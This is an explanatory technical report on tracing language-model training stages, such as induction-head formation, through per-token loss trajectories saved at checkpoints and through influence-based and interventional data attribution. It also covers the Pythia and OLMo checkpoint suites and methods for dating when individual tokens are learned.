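# Explaining training stages with per-example loss trajectories and checkpoint-wise data attribution

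## What training stages are and what it takes to explain one by data

A training stage is a stretch of a neural network's training in which the network gains one recognisable kind of ability or structure. Language models, which most of this research studies, gain these in a rough order. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five small English models and sampled text from them during training. After 100 steps, the models produced almost nothing but commas, full stops and the word "the". After 1,000 steps they repeated stock phrases such as "of the first", and by 10,000 they could usually finish a sentence coherently. Researchers who try to trace a stage to particular training texts follow the model's errors on single words through training, then look for the texts that made those errors shrink.

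### Training, checkpoints and loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. At each training step, a program takes a batch of texts from the training set, computes how well the model predicts each token in them, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Chang and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights for a million steps each, with 256 sequences of 128 tokens in each batch.

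A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one training step. With checkpoints, a researcher can return to the model from, say, step 1,000 and test it on texts chosen after the run ended.

The usual measure of error is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For a token $x_k$, the text $x_{<k}$ before it, and a model with weights $\theta$,

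$$\ell(x_k;\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k}).$$

With base-two logarithms, the loss is measured in bits and called surprisal. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model has a loss of 1 bit on a token when it gives the correct token a probability of one half, and about 10 bits when that probability is one in a thousand. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 15.6 bits on every token, which is roughly the loss at the start of training.

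An "example" in this work is usually a token in context, meaning a token at one position in a text together with the text before it. A word that appears twice on a page is therefore two examples, and a model may predict them very differently. An example's loss trajectory is its loss at each checkpoint of a training run.

Averaging over many tokens gives the familiar loss curve, which in most runs falls smoothly. Chang and colleagues followed a million tokens in context and found that the loss on single tokens often rises and falls suddenly while the corpus average declines steadily. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) explain that if many groups of tokens each have one abrupt drop at a different time, their summed loss falls gradually. They argue that abrupt improvements happen throughout training and that the average hides most of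 them. Testing this requires looking at the separate trajectories, because tokens that all improved gradually would also produce a smooth average.

### Stages that the trainer sets and stages that appear

Some training stages are planned. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes LilMoo, a pair of Hindi language models with about 0.6 billion weights each. One was trained only on Hindi, from the same collection throughout. The other was trained on three successive mixtures of Hindi and English, each containing more of the higher-quality text than the last. The Hindi-only model's training loss improved steadily, while the bilingual model's loss jumped. Fatimah and colleagues attribute the jumps to the changes of mixture.

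Explaining a planned stage by data takes little work, because the trainers know at which step they changed the data. But the jump in training loss at that step is poor evidence of a new ability. Training loss is an average over the text the model is currently reading, so a switch to more predictable text lowers it before any weight changes. Measuring loss on the same tokens at every checkpoint avoids this problem. Planned stages also often change several things at once. In the bilingual run, the learning rate, which sets the size of each shift in the weights, fell during the last stage, so an improvement there might come from the new text or from the smaller steps. Fine-tuning, which continues training a model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, is also a planned stage and needs the same caution.

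Other stages appear while the data stay the same. Chang and colleagues drew every batch from one shuffled corpus, and their models still passed through phases in which their predictions resembled those of simple word-sequence statistics. The best-studied case is induction, in which a model predicts the next token by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text, a model capable of induction will predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

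*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tied this ability to particular attention heads, the components through which a transformer (the standard design for language models) brings information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Two heads in different layers form a circuit. The earlier head marks each position with the token that came just before it. The later head, called the induction head, finds a position whose mark matches the current token and raises the probability of the token at that position. Because the later head needs the earlier head's output, a standard transformer with only one layer cannot form the circuit.

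Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly in dozens of models with two or more layers, in a window between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. As a rough gauge of how much a model gains from context, they also measured how much lower its loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from under 0.15 nats before the window to about 0.4 nats after it, and stayed there for the rest of training. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the average loss curve, which one-layer models did not have. This window is a stage transition, the shorter interval in which a model passes from one training stage to the next. It did not appear to coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and some small models trained on a different dataset went through it in the same way.

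An unplanned transition is harder to explain by data than the jumps in the LilMoo run. If the mix of text is the same before, during and after the transition, a change in the text cannot have set it off. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training samples that contributed most to the formation of induction heads in Pythia, a family of openly documented language models. In the smallest of these models, they found such samples spread evenly over the steps they examined, with no surge at the transition. An explanation by data is therefore narrower here. It can identify the texts that push the weights towards the new structure, and perhaps how much they speed up its formation, but when the push takes effect also depends on what the model has already learned.

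### Improved examples and causal examples

A query example is an example whose loss we want to explain. The examples that improve during a stage are natural query examples, but they need not be the training examples that caused the improvement. The rest of this report relies on this distinction.

Olsson and colleagues used the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* to see what changes during the induction transition. The loss changed mostly on repeated tokens. The model became much better at predicting "leys" in "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times in the paragraph. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now predicted it again. A stage transition can therefore raise the loss on some tokens while lowering it on others. These changes show that the model learned to copy from earlier in the text.

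Which training texts gave the model that habit is a separate question. All predictions share the same weights, so a training step on one text can change the loss on any other. The million tokens that Chang and colleagues tracked came from held-out text, which is kept out of the training set, so none of those tokens can have caused its own improvement.

The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's ability to repeat names came from non-narrative text rather than from stories full of repeated names. The samples with the highest influence on induction heads included XML with many repeated tags and strings, program code, LaTeX, database rows, and a meaningless run of the same four letters.

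*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines two properties of training text that may explain this. Frequency is the probability that a token repeats one from earlier in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeats in which the next token repeats as well. In the paper's worked example, four tokens recur and two of them have the same successor as before, so reliability is one half. Repetitive markup should score high on both. In a novel, the word "the" recurs constantly but usually with a different noun after it, so copying the earlier successor is correct less often. The paper presents the idea that induction heads need repeated pairs as a "naive hypothesis", so this explanation is also uncertain.

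Chen and colleagues scored training samples for their effect on the behaviour of the heads, whereas the *Harry Potter* comparison concerns the loss of particular tokens. Attributing the improvement on "Dursleys" to markup therefore requires assuming that the heads produce that improvement. This is reasonable for small models, since Olsson and colleagues showed that removing the induction heads from such models takes away much of the benefit of context. For their large models, they had only correlational evidence.

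Grouping the improved tokens does not show what caused the improvement either. Kangaslahti and colleagues infer that examples whose losses change together draw on the same newly learned concept. That may well be right, but it would not show where in the training set the concept came from.

### Three claims of rising strength

A study of a training stage can make a claim about timing, influence or intervention. All three can be presented as "explaining the stage by data", but they need very different evidence.

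The claim about timing is that *these tokens improved then*. Write $\ell_q(\theta_t)$ for the loss of a query example $q$ at the checkpoint from step $t$. To support the claim, the difference

$$\ell_q(\theta_{t_2}) - \ell_q(\theta_{t_1})$$

has to be clearly negative over the interval from $t_1$ to $t_2$, larger than the token's ordinary fluctuations, and larger than the change in comparable intervals before and after. This takes checkpoints that lie close together. Olsson and colleagues warn that for their large models they had only 15 points in time, which makes it less surprising that two changes seem to coincide. A claim about timing requires no access to the training data, and by itself supports no conclusion about them.

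The claim about influence is that *these training examples had influence then*. The influence of a training example $z$ on a query $q$ is the effect on $q$ of giving $z$ slightly more weight in training. If $\epsilon_z$ stands for that extra weight, the quantity of interest at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \ell_q(\theta_t)}{\partial \epsilon_z}.$$

A negative value means that the query's loss falls, so $z$ is helpful to $q$, and a positive value means that $z$ is harmful. Retraining the model once for every training example would take far too much compute, so researchers estimate the derivative from a checkpoint.

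The choice of checkpoint affects attribution scores. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a toy network that learns to tell animals from plants first and mammals from birds later. Training on "dog" improved its performance on "sparrow" in the earlier phase and worsened it in the later one. A score from the finished model may therefore misrepresent what happened at a transition. One also needs to compare the scores with those for unrelated queries, because the top-scoring texts may have large effects on everything. Even good scores only estimate the effect of a very small change to the training set, with everything else held fixed. Chen and colleagues, whose method uses influence scores, state that the scores do not in themselves imply causality.

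The claim about intervention is that *changing these examples moves, weakens or prevents the transition*. Testing it requires retraining the model with the chosen examples removed, repeated or reweighted. The new run should start from the same weights and keep the same data order, so that nothing else differs. It also needs a control run in which an equal number of randomly chosen examples get the same treatment. Otherwise, a delay after deletion might only mean that the model had less data to learn from.

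The three verbs in the claim mean different things. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) could speed up, delay or prevent the induction circuit in a model with 3 million weights by reweighting selected tokens. When Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated high-influence samples, the induction heads formed later or sooner, but the runs eventually reached similar induction scores. The heads kept developing even when they blocked the learning signal from 95% of the samples in the window. A subset of the data can evidently change when a transition happens without being necessary for it, so anyone who attributes a transition to a subset should say whether the subset is necessary or only affects the timing.

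A study can reach the strongest claim without using influence scores. Lee and colleagues picked out induction tokens with a simple matching rule and gave them four times the usual weight during short windows of training. Doing this early delayed or disrupted the formation of induction heads, while doing so later sped up their formation. Influence scores help find candidate data when nobody knows in advance what to look for, as is usually the case with a newly found stage.

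The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Save checkpoints and measure the loss of every query token at each of them.
2. Estimate when each token is learned.
3. Group the tokens whose losses fall together.
4. Check whether the pattern holds in other runs and other model sizes.
5. Score training examples for their influence on a group over the interval in which it improved.
6. Follow how those scores change before, during and after the transition.
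7. Change the high-scoring data, train again, and see what happens to the transition.

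## Saving checkpoints and measuring the loss of every token

All the later steps of the procedure use a single table with a row for every query token and a column for every checkpoint. The entry in row $i$ and column $t$ is $\ell_i(\theta_t)$, the loss on token $i$ with the weights from step $t$. Each row, read from left to right, is one token's loss trajectory. To fill a column, a researcher loads one checkpoint, runs it over the texts that contain the query tokens, and records the loss on each query token. These runs are forward passes, in which the model makes predictions without updating its weights.

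An entry records how well the model predicted a token, but not how. Chang and colleagues point out that a model may reach the same surprisal at two points in training in different ways, for instance by using word frequency at first and context later.

### A worked case

Chang and colleagues built such a table for five training runs of a model with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. They took 128 million lines of English from a deduplicated corpus, cut them into sequences of 128 tokens, trained on 80% of these (5.1 billion tokens) and held out the rest. Each run started from different random weights and read the training data in a different order. They drew the million query tokens from 100,000 held-out sequences, ten from each.

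They then had to decide when to save. Had they spread 222 checkpoints evenly over a million steps, the gap would have been about 4,500 steps. The models' predictions came closest to plain word frequencies around step 1,000, so the first checkpoint after the start would have missed that phase completely. Saving every 100 steps throughout would have caught it, but at the price of 10,000 checkpoints per run. They therefore let the gap $s(t)$ grow linearly, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end:

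$$s(t) = 100 + \frac{25{,}000-100}{1{,}000{,}000}\,t = 100 + 0.0249\,t.$$

With a gap of $s(t)$ steps there are $1/s(t)$ checkpoints per step, so the number of checkpoints up to step $T$ is

$$n(T)=\int_0^T \frac{dt}{100+0.0249\,t}=\frac{1}{0.0249}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{0.0249\,T}{100}\right).$$

For $T$ = 1,000,000 this is 40.16 × ln 250, or about 221.7. That makes 221 whole checkpoints, and the untrained model at step 0 brings the total to 222. Solving for the step of the $n$-th checkpoint gives

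$$t(n)=\frac{100}{0.0249}\left(e^{0.0249\,n}-1\right),$$

which puts the checkpoints at steps 101, 205 and so on up to 981,536. About 50 of them lie in the first 10,000 steps, which are only 1% of training. Late in the run each checkpoint comes about 2.5% later than the one before, so the points are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis.

The finished table holds 1.11 billion losses (a million tokens × 222 checkpoints × five runs), which take up about 4.4 GB at four bytes each. The checkpoints take up far more space. Each has 124 million weights at four bytes each, or about 0.5 GB, so all 1,110 take up about 550 GB. Resuming training from a checkpoint, for example with altered data, also requires the saved state of the optimiser, the routine that uses each batch's errors to update the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two further numbers for every weight, which roughly triples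 the total storage.

Filling the table also takes little computation compared with training. Running 100,000 sequences of 128 tokens through one checkpoint means processing at most 12.8 million tokens, or 2.8 billion across 222 checkpoints. Each training run processed 32.8 billion tokens, and a token takes about three times as much computation in training as in a forward pass, because the program must also work out how every weight affected the loss. By this estimate, measuring a run takes about 3% as much computation as training it. The reported computing time suggests a similar share. One model took 2.5 weeks to train on a single graphics card, so five took about 2,100 hours, and Chang and colleagues report 2,220 hours for training and measurement together. The remaining 120 hours are about 6% of the training time, though the rounding in "2.5 weeks" could shift this by a couple of percentage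 points.

A forward pass computes the loss at every position, so keeping the losses for all 128 tokens of each sequence would have added almost no computation, and the table would have taken about 57 GB. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so for a table of a given size, ten tokens from each of 100,000 texts cover a wider range of contexts than every token from 8,000 texts.

### What coarse spacing hides

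A loss trajectory can place a change in time only to within the gap between two checkpoints. Suppose a run has checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 4,000, and the loss on one token drops at step 3,100 and on another at step 3,900. Both drops first appear at step 4,000, so the model seems to have learned the two tokens together. If a token's loss rises and recovers between the two checkpoints, the trajectory doesn't show it.

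This matters for induction in Pythia. A Pythia model trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the window that Olsson and colleagues found, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400. The nearest public checkpoints are from steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and only the one from step 2,000 falls inside the window.

Lee and colleagues found the public checkpoints too sparse between steps 1,000 and 10,000, where there are only 10. They trained a new Pythia model with 14 million weights and saved it every 100 steps up to step 20,000, which gave them 91 checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000. They could stop after 14% of the full run because the transition they wanted to study comes early. The new run used the same dataset in a different order and on different hardware, so an event at step 3,400 may not have happened at the same step in the public run. The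 section on influence at a stage transition covers what the new run showed about induction.

### Public suites of checkpoints

Retraining larger models is often too expensive, so researchers rely on checkpoints that others have published. Pythia is still the usual choice for studying early training. Its extension, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), adds nine new runs for each of the five smallest sizes. The OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data and code along with the weights.

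| Suite | Sizes (weights) | Runs per size | Checkpoints | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | ten, 14M to 12B | one | steps 0, 1, 2, 4, … 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 (154 in all) | public |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | ten, counting the original | as Pythia | pre-shuffled data public for each seed |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | one main run; several second-stage runs for 1B to 13B | nominally every 1,000 steps, in places much sparser | data files and training settings public |
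| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | one main run | throughout all three stages, but none very early | training tokens and script public |

To attribute a change between steps 2,000 and 3,000 to training data, one has to know which texts the model read between those steps. A retraining experiment also requires their original order. The first OLMo release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included tools for reproducing the full order and for looking up the data behind any step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the actual training tokens among the released files. A researcher may still have to rebuild their order from the training script, and should test the reconstruction before trusting any score that depends on it.

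PolyPythias has ten seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices), and a training sequence from one seed does not exist in another. The training program shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences, so each seed cuts the text in different places. To check whether the same data mattered in two seeds, one has to compare documents.

The spacing of the OLMo checkpoints also needs checking before anyone plans a study around it. According to Ai2's *OLMo* code repository, the OLMo 2 checkpoints come at least every 1,000 steps. But Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a separate set of early checkpoints for the smallest model, shares only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 with the main release. The main release therefore evidently has no checkpoint between the untrained model and step 10,000, by which point the model had trained on 21 billion tokens. The early set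 has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 of them, up to step 36,000, as its main data. Ai2 made these checkpoints after the original training, in a second run that started from the same weights. The two runs are not identical, because large training runs are not exactly repeatable even with the same settings. Measuring the loss of the same tokens at the shared steps would show how far the runs have drifted apart.

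Olmo 3 has a similar gap in its published checkpoints. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tracked when models come to prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the preference began to develop by about 100 million tokens, or roughly step 48, where the suite's checkpoints are close enough together to detect it. They could not find when it began in Olmo 3 because Ai2 had published no checkpoints that early.

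A comparison across model suites can be only as fine-grained as the sparsest checkpoint schedule among them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares nine models from four families, with about 20 checkpoints each, roughly one every 20 billion tokens. That may be enough to establish the order in which broad skills appear, but the period when induction heads form would fall entirely within the first gap between checkpoints.

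### Changes in the table that can mislead

If the query tokens come from the training set, their losses can fall just after the model has read them, whether or not it has learned anything general, because a training step directly raises the probability of the tokens in its own batch. In the table, these drops occur at a different step in each row, move when the data order changes, and may reverse afterwards. In the set-up of Chang and colleagues, one pass through the training set took about 156,000 steps, and the model would have trained on every token six or seven times.

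Held-out tokens avoid this if the training set contains no copy of the text. Copies are a real concern with PolyPythias, because van der Wal and colleagues used the version of the dataset that still contains duplicates. For a study of memorisation, training tokens are the right queries, but the table then needs an extra column for the steps at which the model read each one.

**Batch noise.** The last few batches before a checkpoint affect the losses measured there. This noise usually appears as single entries that lie above or below both of their neighbours. Smoothing removes it but also blurs real drops. Chang and colleagues fitted each trajectory with a curve of 25 straight segments over the logarithm of the step. If the segments divide the range from the first checkpoint to the last evenly on this scale, the step number grows by a factor of about 1.4 across each one, and an abrupt drop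 within a segment appears as a slope. It is safer to keep the raw table and smooth a copy.

Some disturbances affect many tokens at once. Two of the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million weights, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy. One of Chang and colleagues' five runs had a small temporary rise in loss around step 500,000. In the table, a spike raises the losses in many rows in the same columns, and those losses fall together if the model recovers. Someone searching for tokens that improve together could easily mistake this recovery for a newly learned ability. Checking a few columns further back usually distinguishes the two, because in a recovery the losses will have been just as low before the spike.

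Most runs raise the learning rate during a warm-up and then lower it until the end. Towards the end, the weights change less at each step and jitter less from batch to batch, and many losses fall slightly at once, across unrelated kinds of token. Subtracting the median change in loss at each checkpoint leaves only the tokens that improved more than the rest, but it also removes any real improvement shared by most tokens. A better check is to resume training from a checkpoint with the learning rate held constant and see whether the losses still fall.

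The learning-rate warm-up can also make the timing of changes hard to interpret. van der Wal and colleagues measured how much the models' internal representations of linguistic features shifted from one checkpoint to the next. The shift peaked around step 2,000, when Pythia's warm-up ends, and then fell roughly in line with the learning rate. Step 2,000 is also inside the estimated induction window, so a burst of change there could reflect the new circuit, the largest weight updates of the run, or both. In the runs of Chang and colleagues, the warm-up lasted 10,000 steps, and the learning rate at step 1,000 was only a tenth of its peak. With a shorter warm-up, the same early phases might well have occurred at earlier steps.

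**Changes of data mixture.** Olmo 3 trains in three stages. For the 7B model, Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* lists 5.93 trillion tokens for the first, 100 billion for the second and 50 billion for the third. The second mixture is 20% code, 19% mathematics and 28% web pages, and the rest includes question-and-answer pairs and instructions. When the second stage begins, one would expect losses on code and mathematics to fall while losses on ordinary prose stay level or rise. The checkpoint names include the stage, so the boundary is easy to mark.

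Checkpoint names can also suggest a sequence that never existed. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) describes the three "ingredients" of an Ai2 model's second stage as phases of training. In the Ai2 repository, the ingredients of OLMo 2 are alternative runs that all start from the end of the first stage and differ in data order. If the table listed them one after another, the losses would show a false jump between runs, where the model returns to its state before the second stage. Merged models should also be left out of the trajectory. The final OLMo 2 7B averages the weights of three such runs, so no single run passed through it.

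A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and the tokenisers of different model suites split the same word differently. The rows of two suites' loss tables then don't match, because a token in context from one table may not exist in the other. Chang and colleagues could compare their five runs row by row because they used the same tokeniser for all of them.

Averaging the loss per token does not solve the problem. Suppose one model has a rare word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.01, a loss of 6.6 bits. Another splits the word into three pieces and gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.95. The pieces' losses add up to 6.9 bits, so the two models predict the word about equally well, yet the second model's average per token is only 2.3 bits. Adding up the losses of each word's pieces makes whole words comparable, as Shirin Abkenar and colleagues do in their test of word forms.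 They also include a closing token, such as a full stop, in each target. Without it, the score for "book" would include cases in which the model would have gone on to produce "books".

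## Finding when each token is learned

A loss table with a million rows is too big to read row by row, so researchers reduce each trajectory to a few numbers. The most important here is the learning time, the training step at the centre of a token's main fall in loss. It is easy to find if the loss falls once and stays low. But many losses fluctuate, fall in several stages or rise again, and then the learning time depends on the method used to find it.

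### Age of acquisition and forgettability

Earlier research had dated the learning of words by fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the average loss over all of a word's occurrences. Chang and colleagues considered single tokens too unstable for this, because their losses can have several peaks and dips. They used their smoothed curves of 25 segments instead, and described each token by four numbers:

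- *Final surprisal* is the mean loss over the last quarter of training.
- *Late variability* is the standard deviation of the loss over the same period.
- *Age of acquisition* is the logarithm of the step at which the smoothed curve first passes the midpoint between chance and the curve's own minimum. Chance is the loss from an even guess over the vocabulary, 15.6 bits.
- *Forgettability* is the sum of all the rises in the smoothed curve.

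Their checkpoints were so far apart late in training that final surprisal and late variability are based on only 11 of the table's 222 columns.

If a smoothed curve falls to 6 bits, climbs to 9, falls to 4 and ends at 5, its forgettability is 3 + 1 = 4 bits. The name is a little misleading, because a rise doesn't always mean that the model got worse. For instance, the rise on the first "Mrs Potter" during the induction transition would count as forgetting.

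The model loses and then fully regains the ability to predict some tokens, but not many. Of the million tokens, 269 were both in the top 5% for forgettability and in the lowest 5% for final surprisal, compared with about 2,500 expected if the two measures were unrelated. For 92% of the 269, the loss rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered.

### What predicts these measures

Chang and colleagues then tried to predict each measure from six simple properties of the text: the token's frequency in the training set, its 5-gram probability (its probability given only the four tokens before it), the length of the context, how common the words in the context are, how varied the token's usual surroundings are, and the token's part of speech. They added these to a linear regression one at a time and recorded how much more of the variance each explained.

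| Measure | Token frequency | Added by 5-gram probability | All six properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5% | 61.2% |
| Late variability | 24.8% | 5.0% | 31.5% |
| Age of acquisition | 76.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| Forgettability | 8.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% |

The losses of frequent tokens end lower, vary less, reach their midpoint earlier and have fewer or smaller rises. Forgetting depends more on how likely a token is after the preceding four tokens than on how common it is overall. Context length adds at most 0.7 percentage points to any of the four measures. Tokens with longer contexts have lower final losses, but they are learned slightly later and less stably.

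The strong effect of frequency on age of acquisition partly follows from how age of acquisition is defined. Loss cannot fall below zero, so the midpoint cannot be below 7.8 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 220. A token that makes up more than 1 in 220 of all tokens will therefore probably pass its midpoint around step 1,000, in the word-frequency phase. This means that the age of acquisition of common tokens mostly reflects when the model learns word frequencies, rather than when it learns to predict those tokens from context.

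The midpoint rule can also give an early date to a token that the model never learns. Chang and colleagues looked at the 122 tokens in both the lowest 1% for 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% for age of acquisition. For 96% of them, the loss never got more than 5% below chance. Such a token's minimum loss is at least 14.8 bits, so the midpoint between chance and the minimum is at least 15.2 bits, and a fall of 0.4 bits may be enough for the token to count as acquired. Researchers should therefore set aside tokens whose loss falls only slightly overall before sorting the rest by age of acquisition. Chang and colleagues suspect that never-learned tokens also explain an odd result in their regression, where tokens with a higher 5-gram probability appeared to be learned slightly later.

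### The sigmoid and the learning pulse

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, went back to the sigmoid and fitted it to single tokens. They wanted to explain why the average loss $L$ of a language model falls roughly as a power law,

$$L(t) = k\,t^{-\alpha} + E,$$

where $t$ is the training step and $E$ is a floor that the loss approaches. Like Kangaslahti and colleagues, they propose that the smooth average hides abrupt drops at different times, in this case one for each token. For token $i$, they write

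$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss goes from about $\ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i$ long before step $\tau_i$ to about $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ long after it. The centre $\tau_i$ is the learning time, and $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop. The sharpness $\lambda_i$ sets how fast the drop happens, and the middle 80% takes about $4.4/\lambda_i$ steps. Wang and colleagues let $\Delta_i$ be negative so that the curve could also describe a token whose loss rises.

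The derivative of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)[1-\sigma(z)]$. The rate at which the token's loss falls is therefore

$$-\frac{d\ell_i}{dt} \approx \Delta_i\lambda_i\,\sigma(z_i)\,[1-\sigma(z_i)], \qquad z_i=\lambda_i(t-\tau_i).$$

Wang and colleagues call this the learning pulse. It is a symmetrical bump that peaks at the learning time, with height $\Delta_i\lambda_i/4$. Its area is $\Delta_i$, because adding up the rate of fall over the whole run gives the total fall.

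The average loss falls at the average of these rates. Suppose now that all pulses have roughly the same shape $g(u)$, where $u$ is the number of steps from the pulse's centre. Token $i$ then contributes $g(t-\tau_i)$ at step $t$, and for $N$ tokens

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(t-\tau_i) = \int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of learning times, which gives the share of tokens learned near $\tau$. The integral is a convolution, which puts a copy of the pulse at every learning time and adds the copies.

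If the pulses are narrow compared with the scale on which $p$ changes, the result is close to $\bar\Delta\,p(t)$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average drop. The average loss then falls fastest when the model is learning the most tokens. If $p(\tau)$ is proportional to $\tau^{-(1+\alpha)}$, integrating gives an average loss that approaches its floor as $t^{-\alpha}$, which is the power law. For example, if $\alpha = 0.3$, the model would learn half as many tokens between steps 10,000 and 20,000 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or a twentieth as many per step.

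### A test on a large training run

Wang and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They measured losses on a fixed validation set at many checkpoints and have published a million of the loss trajectories. The learning rate rose during the first tenth of training and then stayed constant, so late improvements can't come from a falling learning rate. The long warm-up may, however, have shifted the early learning times.

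After an initial period, the average loss followed a power law, and the average of the fitted sigmoids stayed close to it. The distribution of learning times was heavy-tailed. The model learned many tokens early and fewer and fewer later, but it kept learning some throughout the run. Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found similar average pulses in all of them. When they replaced every token's own pulse with a shared one, the reconstructed rate of loss decrease still matched the measured rate. Later sections cover their analysis across model sizes and their use of learning times to reweight training data.

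The order of learning was plausible. On average, tokens from books, papers and general web pages were learned first, then mathematics, then code. Frequent tokens again came before rare ones. For each token, Wang and colleagues also found the shortest context that gave 90% of the predictive performance of the full context. Learning times rose steadily with this length and were latest for tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context.

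Chang and colleagues found almost no effect of context length, but they measured how much text came before the token, while Wang and colleagues measured how much of that text the model needed. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a token with 120 others before it may depend only on the last one.

### One history with several learning times

Two invented tokens, A and B, both start at chance, 15.6 bits. At step 1,000, when the model has learned word frequencies, A drops suddenly to 9 bits and B to 10. At step 8,000, both drop to 3 bits and stay there. The midpoint between 15.6 and 3 is 9.3 bits, so A passes it at the first drop and B only at the second. Their ages of acquisition are 7,000 steps apart, although their losses differ only between the two drops, and only by one bit.

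Fitting a sigmoid gives different dates again. The table shows the centre of the sigmoid that minimises the squared error over a run of a million steps.

| Token | Loss between the drops | Midpoint crossing | Sigmoid over plain steps | Sigmoid over log steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 bits | step 1,000 | step 8,000 | roughly step 2,500 |
| B | 10 bits | step 8,000 | step 8,000 | roughly step 3,000 |

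A single sigmoid has only one drop, so it can't fit two separate drops well. Over plain steps, the first 1,000 steps carry little weight compared with the 7,000 that follow, so the best-fitting curve misses the earlier drop. Over log steps, every doubling of the step number carries equal weight, so both drops affect the fit. The best-fitting curve is then a broad slope centred between the two drops, at a time when neither loss was changing.

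This matters when choosing query tokens to explain a stage transition. Suppose the drop at step 8,000 came from induction. Searching for tokens with an age of acquisition near step 8,000 would find B but miss A, even though A's loss fell by 6 bits at that step. Subtracting each token's loss before the transition from its loss after it would find both. Age of acquisition is better for roughly ordering tokens over a whole run than for finding the ones that changed in one interval.

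### Whether learning is really stepwise

Wang and colleagues present the sigmoid as a simple way to extract a token's main event and don't claim that losses follow it exactly. They conclude that tokens are learned in localised transitions, but fitting sigmoids is a weak test of this, because a sigmoid fit can give a learning time for almost any falling curve.

Suppose a token's loss falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in steps, from step 100 to step 1,000,000. A sigmoid fitted over log steps, with its plateaus at the first and last recorded losses, has its centre at step 10,000, halfway along the logarithmic axis. If the run had stopped at step 10,000, the centre would be at step 1,000. The centre depends on the length of the run because the loss falls steadily, with no single point at which the token is learned. The midpoint crossing has the same weakness, because a longer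 run gives a lower minimum, which shifts the midpoint.

It therefore matters how well the sigmoid fits single tokens and whether another curve fits better, but Wang and colleagues report neither. They show 50 trajectories that they chose for their clear signal, five from each of ten intervals of learning time. These examples show that some tokens improve abruptly at every stage of training, but not how common such tokens are.

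The reported $R^2$ values, between 0.955 and 0.988, measure how well the shared pulse reconstructs the fall of the average loss in four small models with 19 million weights. This test is somewhat informative, because if the loss on every token fell slowly along the same curve, the fitted centres would bunch together and could not reproduce the long tail. But errors in individual fits can cancel out in an average over very many tokens, so the reconstruction can be good even if many of the fits are poor.

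The similarity of the pulses is also less informative than it looks. In each of seven categories of text, the average pulse had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average (1 means the same shape). If Wang and colleagues computed these pulses from the fitted sigmoids, much of the similarity would follow from the method, because all sigmoid pulses have the same shape apart from their height and width.

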